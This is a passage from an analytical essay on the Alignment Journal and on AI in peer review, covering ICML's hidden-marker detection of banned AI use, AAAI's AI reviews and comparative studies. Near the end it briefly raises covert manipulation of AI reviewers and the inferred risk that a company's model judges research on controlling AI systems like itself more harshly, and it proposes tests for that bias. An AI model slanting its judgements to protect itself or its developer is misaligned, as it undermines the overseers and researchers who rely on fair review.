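This leaves out a journal that does moderately well. Such a journal might be useful to the field and still have only one or two willing funders when its first grant runs out. The Alignment Journal acknowledged in its first announcement that philanthropic funders will naturally influence how it develops. Companies already have some connection to it through the editors and advisers they employ, so it will need rules on conflicts of interest even if it never takes their money.

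The founders have repeatedly described the journal's scope as a starting point that the editorial board can widen, narrow or shift. But the journal reviews the subjects its editors know, and the current editors choose new editors by consensus. Before the journal could cover governance, for example, a board member would have to want a colleague who could judge work in that field, and no other member could object strongly. The initial scope may therefore last longer than the founders intend.

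### The first submissions

On 22 October the journal's home page listed four papers under review and none published. No later count seems to be available as of early December 2026. Besides the paper on AI review panels, the list included a model of how badly things could go if an AI system optimised an imperfect version of human values, and a proof that sufficiently capable agents must contain a model of their environment. The fourth was a critical survey of more than twenty methods for controlling a superintelligent AI, which suggests that the editors do not automatically desk-reject surveys.

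All four papers match the journal's stated interests, but this is weak evidence about what research the rules will attract. The journal invited selected authors to submit before it opened submissions to everyone, so the papers probably reflect the editors' choices more than the authors'. The researchers had also presumably chosen their projects before the journal published its criteria.

It is too early to observe any effect on the field. A paper submitted on opening day could have appeared by early December only if the journal had come close to its one-month target. A project started in October because of the journal's scope is unlikely to produce a paper before 2027.

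## Can AI reviewers do the selecting?

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received more than 30,000 submissions for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as a year earlier. To review them, it recruited a committee of over 28,000 people, nearly three times the previous size, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026). Submissions to the management journal *Organization Science* also rose, by 42%, after ChatGPT appeared, according to Cohen's *AI is flooding peer review*. The journal's editors found that manuscripts with more AI-written text were harder to read and more likely to be rejected, though this may be because weaker writers rely on AI more.

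Many reviewers now use AI too. The detection company Pangram classified 15,899 of the ICLR 2026 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. Pangram reports that its software classified no human reviews from 2022 as fully AI-generated, but this was the company's own test and doesn't show how many AI-written reviews the software missed.

Venues disagree about how reviewers may use AI. The *Journal of Finance* lets reviewers draft reports with AI if they check the facts, while the publisher Elsevier forbids reviewers to upload any part of a manuscript to AI tools, according to *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026). In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) let some reviewers use AI to understand papers and polish their reviews, and banned others from using it at all. It applied the ban only to reviewers who had chosen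 it or said they would accept either rule.

The organisers then hid markers in the submitted PDFs that would leave traces in a review copied from an AI model. They found that 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, broke the ban, and a person checked each one. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, put the chance of even one false accusation at 1 in 10,000. ICML rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of the offending reviewers, so co-authors who had done nothing wrong also had their papers rejected. The markers were easy to evade, so the true number of violations was probably higher.

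The essay *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* calls the exercise absurd and argues that conferences have made reviewing so mechanical that people naturally hand it to machines. This may explain why reviewers want to use AI, but these reviewers had agreed not to use it.

### AI feedback for human reviewers

In the most cautious use of AI, people write the reviews and the AI comments on their drafts. ICLR tried this in late 2024, in a randomised experiment on reviews for its 2025 conference. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, in which an AI system checked more than 20,000 randomly selected reviews for vague criticisms, questions already answered in the paper and unprofessional remarks. The system privately sent reviewers suggested changes but did not add criticisms of its own.

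About 27% of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews, compared with 9% of the control group. Some of the selected reviews got no suggestions, mostly because they were already well written. Including these, at least 22% of the selected reviews changed, so the experiment raised the revision rate by at least 13 percentage points. In a blind comparison, researchers preferred the revised version in 89 of 100 cases, although these cases came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions.

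The feedback seems to have made reviews clearer without changing which papers got in. ICLR accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of those with none, a difference that could be due to chance.

### One AI review for every paper at AAAI

AAAI went further and gave each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review one clearly labelled AI review, alongside at least two human reviews. The system examined each paper in five stages, ran code to test calculations, searched for related work and criticised its own draft. It reviewed all the papers in less than a day and cost under $1 per paper. OpenAI, a sponsor of the conference, donated the computing credits. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations, so people still made all the decisions.

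Biswas and colleagues then asked authors and committee members to rate individual reviews, and received 5,834 responses. AI reviews scored higher than human ones on six of nine criteria. Their largest lead, 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to +2, was in identifying technical errors. But respondents thought the AI reviews contained more technical errors themselves and were more likely to overemphasize minor issues. The most common complaint in written comments was that the AI reviews were poor at assessing novelty and significance.

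The respondents knew which reviews came from AI and had chosen to answer, so the survey may not represent everyone. Authors were also more enthusiastic than committee members. Of the committee members, 47% said the AI review had found problems that a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% said it had missed problems a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper.

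### AI against well-paid reviewers

King and Worthington (2026) gave AI a harder test in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. They used 124 manuscripts submitted to rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays carefully chosen experts to comment on drafts before authors send them to a journal. Authors rated the experts' reviews highly, and former journal editors called them among the best they had seen. Claude Opus 4.8, an AI model from Anthropic, reviewed the same manuscripts with the same instructions. In a second version, it had a purpose-written prompt and could search the web.

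OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a model from another company, compared the AI reviews with the 134 human ones and rated the AI review better overall in every pair, according to Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*. Three former editors compared ten randomly chosen pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time, or in 26 of 30 judgements if each editor judged all ten.

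AI judges can favour text written by other AI models, even those from a different company. King and Worthington tested for this by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style. The judge also listed the topics relevant to each paper before comparing the reviews, so it could not choose criteria that suited one of them. In case the judge had rewarded fluent but empty criticism, King and Worthington checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. The AI reviews contained incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate and cited no invented sources.

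Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, objects that the judges had not read the papers. This is fair for the overall ranking, which the AI judge made from the reviews alone, although the check against the manuscripts partly answers it. Musgrave also objects that nothing separated the reviews' form from their substance, but this ignores the rewriting test. Musgrave's better point is that a good reviewer finds the few issues that matter, while a scoring scheme that covers many topics rewards completeness.

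The study's main limitation for an editor is that rapidPeer's reviewers were not helping anyone select papers. The service tells them to help the author revise and not to focus on whether the paper suits a particular journal. King and Worthington have strong evidence that AI can write better comments for authors, but no evidence on whether it can tell which papers to accept. They also did not measure whether authors improved their papers more after reading the AI reviews, or how science would change if many journals switched to AI.

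Another comparison used only human experts as judges. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% of those from each paper's best human reviewer. Two other AI models did about as well as the best human reviewer.

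This comparison probably favors the AI models somewhat. Kim and colleagues told them to raise at most five points, whereas the human reviewers raised almost nine on average, and a reviewer who lists everything will include more trivial points. The study also could not test whether AI would have rejected bad papers, because the journals had accepted all 82.

### Evidence that favours human reviewers

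AI does worse when researchers ask it for a verdict. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) compares human and AI-generated reviews of 8,015 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. If we pick one accepted and one rejected paper at random, the accepted one has the higher average human score about 82% of the time and the higher average AI score 71% of the time.

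The comparison itself may explain part of this gap. AI had written only about a fifth of the reviews, so the human average for a paper usually combined more scores than the AI average and was less noisy. Area chairs had also seen the scores before deciding and may have ignored reviews that looked automated. Finally, the AI reviews came from people quietly delegating their work to a chatbot, which is a less elaborate system than AAAI's.

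AI reviewers can also be too lenient. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes an experiment in which six OpenAI models reviewed 137 manuscripts from a 2017 computational linguistics conference. Four models accepted nearly all of them, and the other two accepted about two thirds. The conference's acceptance rate was below 25%. Nobody had told the models how many papers to accept. An editor could instead accept the papers with the top quarter of scores, but that would not help much if a model gave almost every paper a similar score.

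The Unjournal has compared its expert evaluators' ratings with those of AI models. *Just Ask the Model* reports that the AI ratings were about as useful as those of one more expert, but bunched towards the middle of the scale, and that the models covered the experts' criticisms unevenly. The comparison used only a few dozen papers. Human reviewers also disagree often, so agreeing with an expert as well as another expert does is a modest achievement.

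Smaller studies of journal manuscripts have had mixed results. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 *BMJ Open* articles in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In another study, two editors at a cardiology journal rated reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing who had written each one, and they rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. The results depend on the model, its instructions and the papers, and most of these tests used models that newer ones have since surpassed.

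Two conferences have set up experiments that should give better evidence. For its 2026 conference, NeurIPS randomly assigned volunteers to review each paper without AI, with an AI assistant, or with an assistant and guidance on using it. ICML also used random assignment in its *LLM Policy* so the organisers could compare outcomes under the two rules.

### Is it true, or is it worth reading?

The results make more sense if we separate finding errors from judging importance. Ruslan Rust and colleagues recently gave 15 AI models the three medical papers with planted errors that Schroter and colleagues had given to 607 human reviewers in 2008. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96% of the errors, and the weakest found more than half, according to Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* The reviewers had found 27%. On 58 clinical trials published in 2026,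 AI found up to 99%, so the models had not simply memorised discussions of the older papers.

The computer scientist Nihar Shah called the comparison with people a little unfair, because an AI model doesn't stop looking after it finds a fatal flaw. Greenhalgh made the same complaint about such tests. But a gap of 69 percentage points is too large for this to explain all of it convincingly. An editor would also need to know how many nonexistent errors the models reported.

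Biswas and colleagues planted errors of five kinds in AI papers and compared AAAI's system with a single request to the same model.

| Kind of planted error | Found by AAAI's system | Found with a single request |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 76% | 61% |
| Evaluation of results | 75% | 52% |
| Framing of the problem | 67% | 35% |
| Presentation | 57% | 42% |
| Significance | 45% | 26% |

The system was weakest on significance. The stage dedicated to it found 53% of the planted errors, but some of them were lost when the system combined its findings into one review. An editor's task is harder than finding planted errors, because nobody knows in advance whether a paper will matter in five years.

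In mathematics, computers can already settle most questions of correctness. An author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from the previous ones. A reader still has to confirm that the formal statement of the theorem matches the one in the paper.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, which solved or made progress on 372 problems. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reported in November that about 45% of the manuscripts (about 325) came with proof code that a computer can check.

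Suppose a journal sent all 722 manuscripts to two reviewers each, and each review took ten hours, including seven to check the proof. The reviews would take 14,440 hours, or about seven years of full-time work. Computer checks on 325 of the manuscripts would save 4,550 hours and leave nearly 10,000. Reviewers would spend much of the remaining time deciding whether a theorem was interesting and whether its author had explained it well. Even if every proof came with code, no mathematician could read all the papers, so somebody would still have to select among them.

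A manuscript that solves a known problem has some claim to attention, because a mathematician cared enough to pose the problem. Alignment theory has fewer agreed problems than mathematics. The Alignment Journal's submission about panels of AI reviewers contains a proof. A computer could check that proof, but not whether the theorem applies to real AI systems.

Some developers want AI to judge importance as well. The company QED Science used its system to score 57,455 biology preprints for originality and validity, with the authors' names hidden, and picked out the top 1%. The Scientist's *AI Assistant Tool QED Scores bioRxiv Preprint Quality* reports that papers with higher scores tended to appear in higher-ranked journals. This is weak support for a tool meant to replace journal rank, since a system that copied the journals' mistakes would do even better on the same test. As a more useful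 check, the company also asked experts to compare papers where its scores and journal rank differed.

AI checks could also change what researchers submit. Jessica argues that even when such tools only inform human reviewers, authors will do more of whatever the tools reward and neglect things like better theory or exploratory work. The checks may also become less informative if authors can use them before submitting. ICML gave authors private AI feedback on about 4,500 papers before its 2026 deadline. If every author fixes the errors a tool can find, an editor who runs the same tool learns little about which papers are better.

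### If every venue used the same reviewer

If one journal wrongly rejects a paper, the author can usually submit it to another. Suppose a sound but unusual paper has a 60% chance of rejection at each of three venues. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all three reject it is 0.6³, or about 22%. If all three rely on an AI model that makes the same judgement every time, the chance is 60%.

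Using models from different companies would help less than one might hope. Kim and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that two AI reviewers' criticisms overlapped in 21% of comparisons, against 3% for two human reviewers. Baumann and colleagues also found that AI reviews of the same paper were more alike than human reviews, although their measure partly reflects stock phrases. King and Worthington warn that AI tends towards conventional ideas and could make research more uniform. If so, the papers that every venue rejected would often be unfamiliar ones.

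AI models may also favour authors for their institution, seniority or fame. King and Worthington cite research on models that learned this bias from human text. A journal can remove the names before an AI model reviews the paper. This should work better than it does with human reviewers, who hear about each other's work at seminars. But a model that was trained on the preprint, or can search the web, may still identify the author.

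Automated reviewers are open to manipulation too. Baumann and colleagues found that purely cosmetic rewriting raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points. Some authors have tried to influence AI reviewers covertly, which most conferences forbid. Polished writing also sways human reviewers, but authors can't test drafts on the particular people who will review the paper. King and Worthington suggest that editors use instructions that authors never see, to make it harder to test drafts on AI reviewers.

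King also asked whether OpenAI and Anthropic should be deciding what counts as good science. The question is especially awkward in alignment, where the research may criticise those companies' models or propose ways to restrict them. A company could train its model, deliberately or not, to judge papers that threaten its business more harshly. A model might also undervalue research on controlling systems like itself, even if nobody at the company intended this. Both risks are inferred, since none of the studies described here tested for them. An alignment journal would not let a company's employee decide alone on a paper that criticised the employer, and the same rule should apply to the company's AI.

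Editors could look for this bias with a version of the experiment on Vernon Smith's paper. They would show several AI models the same report of a safety failure, changing only the name of the company whose model had failed, and check whether each reviewer was harsher when that company was its own developer. They could also compare the scores AI reviewers give to papers that argue for tighter and looser control of AI systems, though human experts would first have to agree that the papers were equally good.

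### The Alignment Journal's plans and Mirror

The Alignment Journal's founders do not intend to let AI choose papers. In a post about adapting to AI, written before the journal opened, they said they could not realistically stop reviewers from using AI and would rather change reviewers' incentives. Their tentative policy draws on The Unjournal's, which allows some uses of AI with disclosure but discourages relying on it for overall ratings.

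Reviewers would have a financial incentive to pass off AI reports as their own work. Under the payment schedule proposed in April, a reviewer would earn $600 for delivering a standard review of a 20-page paper a week early, and specialised services sell AI reports for about $30. The founders are counting on reputation to deter reviewers from doing this. But the journal names reviewers only when it accepts a paper, so someone who submitted a careless AI review of a rejected paper would risk their reputation only with the editors.

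The founders' first priority was a tool to help with desk review. It would look for mistakes that an editor can confirm quickly, such as a faulty inference or a failure to address a standard counterargument. At first, editors would treat its findings as information. If the tool proved accurate, the journal might return flagged papers to their authors automatically, before any editor saw them. Authors could resubmit once they had considered the criticism and fixed any real problems.

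Automatic return would give AI a small part in selection, and even a fairly accurate tool could make many mistakes. Suppose 40 of 200 submissions have a serious error, and the tool flags 90% of those and 10% of the sound papers. It would flag 36 flawed papers and 16 sound ones, so almost a third of the flagged papers would be sound. Their authors could resubmit, which limits the harm, but a newcomer might give up. The founders point out that the journal is small enough for editors to check every flag by hand, and editors should probably do that for a long time before automating anything.

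The founders also want AI to suggest reviewers. Standard tools rely heavily on who cites whom, so they can miss the connection between two groups that study the same problem in different terms. A language model may find that connection, and an editor can quickly dismiss a bad suggestion. This seems the most promising of the plans for a field spread across several disciplines, because the AI helps to find human reviewers without replacing them.

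Reviewers might also receive an AI report on the paper, but only after submitting their own reviews, so that it doesn't influence their first reading. Later, the founders may try private feedback like ICLR's, or an AI arbitrator that considers both sides of a dispute between author and reviewer. They expect arbitration to work better for factual disputes than for disagreements about importance, which fits the evidence on what AI reviewers do well.

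After publishing these plans, the founders added a note about a far more radical experiment, *Mirror: An Automated Journal of AI Interpretability*. AI models conduct and write all of its research, which is also about AI models. Much of it tries to explain a model's behaviour by breaking down its internal computations. The founders said they would be curious whether anyone found the journal valuable.

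Mirror could publish much faster than a journal that has to recruit people, and it could publish descriptive interpretability work, which the Alignment Journal mostly excludes. But if similar models carry out the research and judge it, they may share blind spots. The concern about AI judging research on AI also applies to every paper. Human researchers could test Mirror by repeating the experiments in a random sample of its papers and recording how many findings held up and how many of the papers they would have wanted to read.
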